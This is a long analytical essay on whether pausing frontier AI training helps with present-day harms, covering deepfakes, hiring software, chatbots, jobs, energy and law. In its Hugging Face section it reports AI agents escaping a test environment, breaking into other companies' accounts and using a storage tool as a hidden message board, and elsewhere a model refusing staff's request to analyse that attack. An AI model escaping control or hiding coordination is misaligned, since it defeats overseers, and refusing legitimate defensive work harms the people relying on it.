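| Harm | Effect on the harm as it is now | Effect on its future growth | Rules that act on it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | None | Small, because image generators need far less computing power than frontier models | Removal deadlines for platforms; bans on "undressing" tools |
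| Biased decisions on benefits or hiring | None | Small | Discrimination law; testing and disclosure duties |
| Chatbots used by children | None | Unclear | Age limits; product liability |
| Job loss | Small | Possibly large if the pause is long | Limits on automating particular jobs; taxes and income support |
| Data center energy use | Some reduction, unless the computers switch to other work | Possibly large if companies build less | Limits on construction or electricity use |
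| AI agents breaking into computer systems | Small | Large, but a one-sided pause could weaken defenders | Hacking law; incident reporting; security standards |

People can make sexual deepfakes without a frontier model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford study that counted downloadable deepfake models, found that people had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. A user can make one of these models by training a general image generator a little further on pictures of a particular person. This can take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a well-equipped home computer.

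The same study partly supports the reply that harms grow with capability. Uploads of deepfake models jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better image generator that users could cheaply adapt. That December, 44 percent of the Flux adaptations in the study's sample from Civitai, the site that hosts most deepfake models, targeted identifiable people. There would probably be fewer deepfakes if Flux had never come out. But a moratorium on frontier models would hardly have prevented its release, since the Future of Life Institute proposed limiting computation, and training an image generator takes far less of it than training GPT-4 did. A pause broad enough to include Flux would also have covered many small developers.

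Adding a feature to an AI product can be enough to cause harm. In late December 2025, Elon Musk announced that users of X could have its chatbot, Grok, edit any picture posted there with one click. In *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that it made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The count includes pictures of people in swimwear, and the researchers did not see the users' requests, so they could not tell how many of the people shown had consented. The company limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical restrictions on undressing people five days later. The problem continued, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After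 xAI Pledge* (2026). A halt on training would not have stopped the company from adding the feature, but a rule on what image tools may do to photographs of real people could have.

Such rules now exist in the United States, where the Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image, real or AI-generated, once the person shown makes a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing this duty on May 19, 2026, with fines of up to $53,088 per violation, according to National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). Victims whose requests go unanswered can report the platform to the agency, as FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains. But victims must find an image before they can request its removal, and by then others have seen it.

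Since December 2, 2026, the European Union has banned the sale and use of AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover. On the first day, the European Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban is too new for anyone to know how well it works, and models on home computers are harder to inspect than app stores.

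Software that sorts job applicants or benefit claims can be even further from the frontier. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that many deployed systems use regression, a statistical method much older than modern AI, with variables that people chose by hand. A welfare agency could keep running such a system throughout a ten-year pause. An employer that wanted to replace its old scoring software with a language model could buy one already on sale. More capable models might or might not make fairer decisions, so the reply about growing harms is weak here.

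Discrimination law already applies to employers whatever tools they use, but a rejected applicant rarely knows that software produced the score, or how it scored everyone else. The EU's AI Act is meant to help by imposing duties on "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software and systems that decide who gets public benefits. But European governments have put off those duties for stand-alone systems until December 2, 2027, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans AI-generated sexual deepfakes as high-risk rules face delays* reported. The same package of changes also banned the undressing apps. Europe will therefore go another year without a rule for the harm that most needs its own, and a pause on frontier training would not bring the date forward.

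The best-known cases about children and chatbots also concern products already on the market. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) describes two lawsuits, Garcia v. Character Technologies and Raine v. OpenAI, over teenagers who took their own lives after forming close relationships with chatbots. A training pause would leave such chatbots online, and its effect on later ones is hard to predict. A more capable chatbot might hold a lonely child's attention for longer, or it might be better at recognizing a crisis and directing the child to help, depending mostly on what the company trains it to do. A carelessly written pause could make things worse if it stopped companies from retraining existing models to behave more safely.

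The GUARD Act, a bill by Senator Josh Hawley, would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors. In April 2026 it had a dozen cosponsors from both parties, and Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) described it as the pending AI bill most likely to become law. The magazine opposed the bill. Chatbot companies would have to freeze every account until its user gave proof of age, such as a government ID or biometric data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that this could tie every conversation to a verified identity. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, imposed a narrower ban on AI in elementary and middle schools, according to TechRadar's *Nothing has to be*. His ban applies regardless of how capable the AI is, but it doesn't cover the phones children use at home.

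### Where capability matters more

Job loss is a better case for the moratorium's supporters, although the losses so far are hard to measure. Townhall's *What's Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026), a conservative column hostile to regulation, cites a study of 22,000 companies in which the heaviest users of AI increased their white-collar employment by 10.2 percent and their entry-level employment by 12 percent. But successful companies may both hire more people and buy more AI, and their gains may come at the expense of competitors that shrink. The column also notes that the United States has added 19 million jobs since a 2013 Oxford study put about half of all jobs at risk, but total employment can rise while illustrators or translators lose their work.

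If mass unemployment requires AI systems that can do whole jobs, a pause on building them would delay it. But a pause would not bring back the commissions an illustrator has already lost, and it might not stop such losses from spreading. Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI's effects on society are limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by how fast models improve. If they are right, employers could spend years of a pause working out how to replace people with existing models.

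Rules aimed at particular jobs have drawbacks too. Reason noted that Hawley also wants to ban driverless cars to protect unionized truck drivers. Kapoor and colleagues give resistance to self-driving cars as an example of putting the status quo ahead of progress, because they regard the cars as safer than human drivers. On that view, a ban saves drivers' jobs but leads to more crashes. Income support funded by a tax on AI companies would avoid this trade-off, but it would compensate people for lost work without preserving it.

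A pause on training could reduce AI's energy use, but mostly as a side effect. The result would depend on what companies did with their idle computers. Data centers both train models and run them for customers, so a company that cancelled a large training run could use less electricity, or it could use the same chips to answer more questions. A six-month pause would probably have little effect on construction, since companies plan and finance data centers years ahead. A pause with no end date might make investors doubt that more data centers would be needed. A limit on new data centers, or on the power they draw, would act on energy use directly.

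Among present-day harms, a pause is best suited to agents that break into computer systems, as OpenAI's did in 2026. It would keep companies from training agents more capable than the ones that escaped. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for frontier developers, says such agents also get harder to oversee as they improve. She told the Associated Press that it was becoming harder to understand why models do what they do (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). But the agents that carried out the hacks already exist, and a halt on training would not stop anyone from testing or using them.

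A halt could also make this harm worse. Townhall argued that slowing AI would hold back the defenders of computer systems without restraining criminals or Chinese military laboratories. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, staff there asked Claude to help analyze the attack. Claude refused, so they used a Chinese model. This example only weakly supports the argument, because the obstacle was a restriction on what Claude would do, not its capability. If a pause covered every country, attackers' models would stop improving too. The argument is stronger against a pause by American companies alone, which could leave defenders with older models than their attackers.

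Some remedies are ordinary. By Townhall's account, the agents got in with logins that engineers had carelessly left in public posts, and a company can fix that without any new AI law. Reporting rules would help regulators learn from each incident. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the July escape and announced it publicly, but American state laws may be poorly suited to such events, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

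### Enforcing existing law

If a pause does so little for most of these harms, one alternative is to use existing laws. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in The American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) asked, "Why panic when you could just use existing laws?" They thought Coxon's warning had set off a mass panic, and that panic was the worst possible setting for making policy.

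In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, wrote that product liability law covers defective or dangerous goods and that tort law requires companies not to act negligently or recklessly. Consumer protection law can apply when a business's failure to take precautions injures people. State attorneys general can sue, and courts can hold executives personally liable. Several judges have already allowed such suits against AI companies to proceed.

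AI companies may also lack a defense that protected social media companies for decades. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Most lawyers don't think it covers what a company's own model writes, according to *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026). By June, one of the wrongful-death and defamation cases against AI companies had ended in a settlement.

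Existing law fits some of the six harms much better than others. The parents in the chatbot cases have somebody to sue, and a rejected job applicant has a claim if there is evidence of discrimination. But an employer that replaces a worker with software usually breaks no law, and neither does a data center that uses a lot of electricity. It is also unclear whether hacking law fits an agent that breaks in by itself. Khan wants prosecutors to hold executives accountable for the agents' hacks, but the main federal hacking statute punishes intentional access, and a prosecutor might struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI intended it.

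Even a good legal claim needs someone willing to bring it. Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI companies depend on, agreed in September to buy Hugging Face. Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* reported that Khan thought the deal made a lawsuit against OpenAI unlikely, since Nvidia wants OpenAI to keep growing. She also doubted that the Trump administration would seriously investigate executives who have lunch with the president, even though the FTC had just confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. Asked in WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026) whether lawsuits might take too long, she said they could.

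People disagree about whether existing law is enough to address present-day AI harms. The conservative think tank AEI opposes a separate body of liability law for AI and would hold organizations responsible for discrimination, fraud or negligence in the same way whether a person or a machine was the source. Advocates of stronger liability answer that civil rights and consumer protection rules were written long before AI, as The Fulcrum summarizes their case. Some lawmakers also seem to think that victims can't easily sue under current law. Hawley's AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products so that parents could sue over harm to their children, and a House Democrat published a draft bill in October to make suits against developers easier, according to Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

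Khan treats enforcement as a first step. She also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing of advanced systems, independent oversight, and breaking up the largest AI companies. But she objects to waiting for new laws, because officials could enforce existing ones while Congress debates.

### Resilience and public oversight

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan propose another alternative to a halt. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, in which case safety can't depend only on controlling the models. They want a range of defenses and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a company that removes leaked passwords is safer from OpenAI's agents, a criminal using an older model and a teenage hacker.

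They also want to reform institutions to cope with AI, and they object to both halting the technology and freezing institutions as they are. They think some of the AI industry's fiercest critics share its executives' mistaken belief that capability decides everything, and so concentrate on slowing its growth. The three still grant that slowing "can buy valuable time" to shape AI's effects.

So far this is more a research program than a remedy. Their new organization plans to measure AI's harms, study how AI disrupts labor markets and propose ways to make society more resilient. That may eventually help people who lose their jobs. Resilience is a less attractive answer to deepfakes, because it could easily come to mean expecting women to put up with them.

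Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official who oversaw its recommendation on AI ethics, objected to Amodei's first plan in a September 2026 column, arguing that companies that profit from AI should not decide how much risk everyone else accepts. She asked who would choose his "embedded evaluators" and whether an industry-run body should make decisions that affect all of humanity. She wanted an independent public institution with enough money and expert staff to monitor AI companies. President Trump had asked frontier companies in an executive order to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them, and Ramos pointed out that assessing a model that quickly would take a great deal of public expertise.

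Such an institution would be useful against break-ins by frontier agents, but it might never examine a county's benefits software. Schonander and MacCarthy therefore suggest two laws, one for catastrophic risks from frontier models and the other for decision software and a range of consumer harms. They would address energy use and jobs later. Those are two of the harms that a long pause might affect most, so a moratorium could add something to their plan even for people who never think about extinction.

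Ramos welcomed Amodei's call for a pause because governments need time to build public oversight, and she thought a pause called by the government would arouse less suspicion than one proposed by the industry. In her view, the value of a pause depends on what officials do during it. If they hired no inspectors and wrote no rules, companies would resume training under the same weak supervision, and the people harmed by older systems would have gained nothing.

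## The case that present and future harms can be addressed together

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) took the distraction argument from editorials, interviews and blog posts and rewrote it as premises and a conclusion to test each step. They found little evidence that concern about existential risk comes at the expense of people AI is harming now. At least one of the seven authors had an interest in the answer, because Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the 2023 pause letter.

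### The distraction argument as premises and a conclusion

The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- Hype about AI grows, and so does investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing that the industry should regulate itself.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate their bills on AI that may exist one day.

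The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect occurs, whether such talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present-day harms.

Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the paper found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. The more likely explanation, according to the paper, is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rush to build more such systems then made people worry. Extra investment also need not hurt people whom AI harms today, since some of it could pay for work on present-day problems.

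Swoboda and colleagues were similarly doubtful about the two effects that concern companies. Executives are prominent in AI policy debates, but they were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. Their wealth and power seem to explain their prominence better than talk of extinction does. Companies also have to respond to present-day embarrassments. In 2024 Google's chief executive told staff that the Gemini model's biased images were unacceptable, and the company took the feature offline. The same year, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to regulators. Swoboda and colleagues took this as a sign that the company wanted less discussion of all kinds of harm.

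Their main example of a political leader was Gavin Newsom, the governor of California. In September 2024 he signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it ignored smaller, specialized systems that might do as much damage. President Biden's executive order on AI had also covered bias, fraud and job losses.

The paper called the claim of distraction "largely unsupported", relying partly on data that Erich Grunewald collected in 2023 on policy, public interest and funding. That is a fair judgement of what critics had shown, but it doesn't establish that there was no distraction. Legislators spent time passing the bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed, and their time is one of the things that might run short. The examples are also from 2024 or earlier. By the autumn of 2026 members of Congress were proposing to ban superintelligence,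 so the answer to whether politicians concentrate on future AI might be different today.

Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. A company could talk very abstractly about future systems while explicitly playing down what its current ones do. A legislature could pass rules that apply only once models reach a future level of ability. There may also be trade-offs in technical work. A team worried about present-day harms might prioritize removing biased and toxic material from a model's training data, while a team worried about existential risk might consider that ineffective.

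Zvi Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false, because learning of a new danger from a technology rarely makes its other dangers seem smaller. He also thinks most things that help with present-day harms either help with existential risk or don't affect it. He allows for exceptions when money is limited, when a quick fix for today's models would fail on stronger ones, and in politics, where focus can be scarce. The exception for politics is a large one, since the critics' complaint is mostly about politics.

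Mowshowitz sees sharper conflicts among the future risks themselves. Someone afraid that one government will use AI to seize power may want many countries and companies to have it, which alarms someone who fears that nobody can control it. He also thinks that, if anything, the camp focused on present harms has hurt the camp focused on future risks, because hostility to "AI ethics" made even the word "safety" unwelcome in the Trump administration. This is his impression as an observer, and he gives no count of hearings or bills to support it.

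### How likely a disaster must be to deserve attention

Some critics object to discussing extinction at all while present-day harms go unremedied, as *Nature* did in its 2023 editorial. The philosopher Huw Price co-wrote one reply to the editorial. In a second reply, *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he accused the editors of overlooking a basic rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it.

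Price's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the evening before that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management was aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a much stricter standard, perhaps that of commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights.

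Carissa Véliz contrasted two extinction forecasts, and even the lower one, 0.38 percent by the end of the century, is about 38,000 times as high as that per-flight risk. A risk per flight isn't directly comparable to a risk per century, but the gap is so wide that AI would pass Price's test under almost any conversion. Price responds to doubts like Véliz's about such forecasts by arguing that risk managers often have to rely on imprecise and disputed probabilities from expert judgment, because doing nothing is also a choice.

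One objection is that this rule would let anyone block anything by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger gets a man's wallet by promising him an absurdly large reward. Price agrees that the rule needs some limit and would base it on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But he thinks the problem doesn't arise for AI, because leading scientists are among those worried and the probabilities they give are far from tiny. He claims only that *Nature*'s editors could not have been sure enough that these scientists were wrong, not that they are right.

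The rule sets a low bar for taking a risk seriously, so it works well against the demand to stop talking about catastrophe. It is less useful to a committee chair with ten hearing days, because it doesn't determine how many days each risk should get. Sexual deepfakes and biased benefits decisions are already happening, so they meet any bar for being taken seriously. Price wants people to work on both kinds of risk and on the connections between them. He quotes two Cambridge researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who pointed out that decisions made about a technology now can heavily constrain later choices.

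### Whether present and future harms are separate problems

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh disputes the assumption, made by both sides so far, that present-day harms and existential risk are separate issues competing for attention. In a 2023 CNN interview, Geoffrey Hinton said that his concerns were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that the kinds of harms that concern Gebru could become existentially serious if enough of them built up together.

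Kasirzadeh uses the term decisive risk for the usual picture of AI risk, a single abrupt catastrophe. In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, a superintelligence told to make paperclips takes over more and more of the world's resources to do so. Each gain in computing power makes the next easier, and nobody can stop the system. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken the systems a society depends on, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

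To illustrate it, she imagines the year 2040. Deepfakes and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Fragile markets crash, riots break out during the blackouts among people who no longer trust what they read or hear, and governments are too busy with their own crises to organize a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

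Most parts of the scenario are larger versions of harms that critics of the pause letter already campaign against. If the scenario is plausible, work on disinformation or surveillance is also work on existential risk, and the argument that existential risk distracts from present harms is much weaker.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as Covid showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. But Covid is an awkward example, since those economies recovered. The scenario gives a much better account of how a crisis could spread than of why the damage would be permanent. It also depends heavily on the initial attack, and a system able to black out three continents at once would be dangerous even to a healthy society. Swoboda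 and colleagues use "existential risk" mainly to mean extinction, so in their terms a collapse that left survivors would be a catastrophe but probably not an existential one.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions or predict how they would combine. Kasirzadeh thinks this complexity makes her account more realistic than the paperclip story, and she calls for simulations and for monitoring that could detect early warning signs. Legislators cannot yet use either to judge whether the danger is growing.

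People harmed today may also have reason to be wary of this argument for helping them. If discrimination matters because it weakens society before a collapse, then harms that affect only one person will get the lowest priority. Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social harms have existential implications. A girl whose classmates are sharing a fake nude image of her deserves help even if her case doesn't make a collapse more likely.

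Carina Prunkl, one of Swoboda's co-authors, had earlier questioned the division on different grounds. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) argues that sorting AI problems into "near-term" and "long-term" combines four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each is a matter of degree, and a problem that seems near-term on one is often long-term on another. Software that assesses benefit claims may use a decades-old design, yet the inequality it causes could last for generations. Researchers who study today's systems for their immediate effects will miss that, and so will researchers who study only very advanced AI.

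The labels also lead people to misread each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think their actual disagreement was about whether it was important, or even possible, to do useful work on the problem in advance. Disagreements like this would remain without the labels. Someone who wants to help people alive today and someone who wants to prevent the worst possible outcome will still choose different work, even if they agree on all four questions.

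### The break-in at Hugging Face

A harm can also move from one category to the other. An AI system escaping its developer's control and attacking other people's computers was a typical example of a speculative harm until July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. By Prunkl and Whittlestone's four questions, the AI involved was among the most advanced in existence, but the effects were immediate, certain and fairly small.

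Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but did not know whose it was. The system had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. OpenAI then said that its own models were responsible, including one it had not yet released, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A week later, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had got into four accounts on four services.

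For the people affected, the Hugging Face incident was much like any other data breach. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords, and to check their accounts for unusual activity. A consumer protection agency checking whether users' information was safe would have to start from the same records as an official worried about loss of control, who would want to know how the agents escaped and why nobody stopped them.

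Those records turned out to matter, because in August OpenAI admitted in a technical report that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. One was the agents' use of a software storage tool as an improvised message board. By then Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An outside body that received such signals from all three companies might have noticed a pattern that none of them could see alone.

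The incident is evidence that at least one kind of warning about future AI deserved to be taken seriously. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, which would require far more capable agents that people can't stop even after noticing them. It also shows how quickly such an event can draw lawmakers toward the larger danger. Nate Soares, who had struggled for years to interest politicians in extinction, went to Washington that autumn to meet one representative. About six came through the room and asked how much time was left and what they should do, according to an account quoted in Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. They might otherwise have spent the afternoon on voice-cloning scams, or on something unrelated to AI.

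### Measures that serve both aims

A law that requires companies to produce records could help with both present and future harms if the officials working on each can use the same records. The clearest example is incident reporting, which would require a company to tell a public body when its system causes or nearly causes serious harm. Reports from several chatbot companies about suicidal teenagers could reveal a common fault before the first lawsuit reached court, and reports of AI agents leaving their test environments could reveal faults that might lead to loss of control. Much depends on how the law defines serious harm. If it counts only deaths or very large financial losses, companies would not have to report that their systems were used to make deepfakes of students throughout a school.

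Outside audits would let people outside a company examine its models and data. With the same access, one team could look for discrimination and another could test whether a model helps people make weapons. But these tasks require different skills, and if the law requires auditors to look only for weapons risks, they will probably not discover that a model marks down applicants with foreign names.

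Liability gives a company a reason to be careful even when nobody can predict what will go wrong, so regulators would not have to decide in advance whether the next disaster will involve a lonely child or a hacked power grid. It is weaker against the largest harms, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth and nobody could sue after human extinction. Liability therefore does more for the people AI is harming today, although a company that expects to pay for small failures may also prevent some large ones.

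Whistleblower protection is perhaps the easiest of these for both sides to support. Employees often learn of a problem long before regulators do, whether it is a companion app that encourages self-harm or a model that has started to deceive its testers. The whistleblowers who complained about OpenAI's agreements in 2024 wanted staff to be free to go to regulators, and a law guaranteeing this could cover both kinds of problem without ranking them. It would not address deepfakes that people make at home with downloaded software, because no employee would see them being made.

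Kasirzadeh suggests that regulators for finance, health, energy and other sectors each watch for AI problems in their own field and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. A central body would oversee the most advanced models, with strict rules for development and plans for emergencies. The sector regulators' work could help people harmed today even if her theory of gradual collapse is wrong.

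At least one politician has campaigned on addressing both present and future harms. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who sponsored the state's AI safety law, ran for Congress in 2026. His platform included mandatory reporting and independent testing for frontier models, and a tax on AI use and on shares in frontier companies to fund payments to people who lose their jobs to AI. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, 35 percent to 39, but Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* warned against reading the result as a verdict on AI safety. Lasher had been the favorite throughout and was supported by the retiring congressman and the governor.

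### Where the aims conflict

Other measures help one side at the other's expense. The clearest recent case involves preemption, a federal rule that would stop states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, described a draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan that would have imposed safety rules on frontier developers and, in return, given the industry preemption of many state laws on AI development.

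The draft bill was at least worth considering for someone who cares only about catastrophe. Leicht wrote in *the flood* that the gains in safety would "unmistakably be real", even though the state laws were strong and a better deal might come along. Prominent AI safety groups rejected the draft outright. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. The advertisements did not mention what the bill would do for safety.

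The conflict was real, but it wasn't simply between present and future harms. Some of the strong state laws, including the one Bores sponsored, are about frontier models, so a group could have opposed the deal solely because it feared catastrophe. The advertisements are more telling because a safety organization that needed the public's help chose to campaign on present-day harms.

Data centers are different because people concerned about present harms and people concerned about future ones may support the same restriction, but it mostly helps the first group. In November 2026, voters in ten US states decided local and state questions about data centers. They backed new restrictions or rejected new developments in 44 of the 45 cases with a complete count, according to the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*. A restriction may spare people near a proposed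 site the noise and higher electricity bills, but the company can build in another state or country, and its engineers can still improve their models by using computing power more efficiently. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk, therefore thinks that preventing a catastrophe may require rules on AI development itself.

People also disagree about how open powerful AI models should be. Tight restrictions on a model may keep it from terrorists, but they also shut out academics, as Kapoor and Narayanan objected in 2023. A law could partly satisfy both sides by limiting access to approved researchers, though an official would still have to decide who counts as a researcher.

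### A shared campaign against AI companies

Some campaigners think these conflicts matter less than having the same opponent. In *I was Zohran's campaign manager*, themayadecline (2026) argued that the fight for AI safety is fundamentally a fight to limit corporate power, like those that unions and the populist left have fought before. The pseudonymous writer managed Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York and is now a senior adviser to a group called Guardrails Alliance. The piece appeared in November 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about existential risk.

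According to themayadecline, any rule strong enough to reduce existential risk, such as a pause on frontier models or a ban on superintelligence, would also reduce AI companies' profits. So would laws against using AI to deny people health benefits, replacing workers without compensation, or putting chatbots in schools. themayadecline concludes that the companies will resist all of these measures, so people who want any of them should fight together. The post adds that the harms those laws target wear down society's ability to withstand a catastrophe, which is close to Kasirzadeh's argument. themayadecline also advises safety campaigners not to count on Anthropic as an ally, arguing that as a public company it will put profit first.

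There is some evidence that voters already think this way. In The New Republic's *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, a candidate for Congress described planning to avoid AI for the first few months of the campaign, but voters brought it up at every event in the first week. Parents asked about scams aimed at their elderly relatives and about children hurting themselves, and a 73-year-old watermelon grower worried that "rogue bots" might kill everyone. A candidate's anecdotes are weak evidence, but they are consistent with a poll that autumn by the Democratic analyst David Shor, which Mowshowitz quoted. Eighty percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause widespread job losses within ten years, and 64 percent thought it likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, so at least 44 percent thought both.

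Organizations have also built such alliances. Encode, an advocacy group that Sneha Revanur founded at 15, works with family-first conservatives, grieving mothers, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* suggested that the range of people who distrust AI, from Sanders to Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, could become a "political juggernaut".

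Groups with the same opponent have a reason to work together, but they still have to decide what to ask for. A company could agree to keep chatbots out of schools and go on training stronger models. Some parents might then leave the coalition because they had won what they wanted. Conversely, frontier companies could accept strict testing in return for protection from lawsuits over the harms they cause today.

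Several observers expect the people worried about catastrophe to be the side that loses out, though this is uncertain. In April 2026 Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* called their concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. Leicht pointed out that environmental and labor groups have larger lobbies and more voters behind them, so they will tend to prevail when the coalition has to make trade-offs. When Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez presented their AI Data Center Moratorium Act, Sanders spoke at length about existential risk, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs.

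That bill was an attempt at a shared agenda. It would halt the building of data centers until Congress had made AI safe, spread its economic gains and kept it from raising electricity prices. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called it a "progressive policy grab bag" that applied one unwieldy solution to many separate problems. Lasher's victory speech in June gives another hint of how candidates rank these problems. He promised to protect "our kids, our jobs, our environment" from the AI companies' influence, a list that did not mention catastrophe.

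Campaign money may make it harder to address both kinds of harm together. The industry's main political fund spent more than $8 million against Bores, and funds that favor AI safety spent well over twice that to support him. If people worried about catastrophe provide much of the money and everyone else provides most of the votes, neither group can easily ignore the other. But donors can decide which problems a campaign works on between elections, when voters aren't watching.

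People who expect a catastrophe soon also question whether a coalition can act in time. In November 2026, Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI doom, raised this doubt in *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?* with Brendan and Randan Steinhauser, two Republican organizers who are recruiting parents and religious leaders to the cause. Shapira was skeptical of data center protests and step-by-step legislation. The Steinhausers answered that such campaigns build the alliances that any law on superintelligence would need. They may be right about how laws get passed, but they are asking people who think the danger is only a few years away to start by campaigning on issues like electricity bills.

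## The case for a moratorium, from future catastrophe and from present-day harms

Supporters of a halt answer the charge of crowding out in two ways. Some accept that their campaign may delay other laws but believe the danger justifies it. Others make present-day harms part of the case for a halt, and in 2026 they put that case into a bill.

### Why some supporters put catastrophe first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, did not sign the 2023 pause letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than none, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. His co-author Nate Soares gave the reason in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (September 2026), writing that if anyone builds smarter-than-human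 AI with methods like today's, "the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die". Someone who believes this can agree that losing a year of work on deepfakes would hurt real people and still accept the loss, because a law against deepfakes would protect no one if humanity went extinct.

Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers about the technology's future, writes in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that people around her worry far too much about regulating AI badly. She calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" compared with those of underregulation, and thinks a badly designed rule will most often just slow AI down by accident. She also sees little risk of an extremely long halt, and compares people who fear one to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again.

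Grace was weighing a halt against the benefits of AI, and her reasoning doesn't apply perfectly to laws that a moratorium campaign displaces. A country that stops AI development for too long can start again, but the harm to a girl whose classmates have all seen a fake nude image of her is permanent. That harm may still be small compared with extinction.

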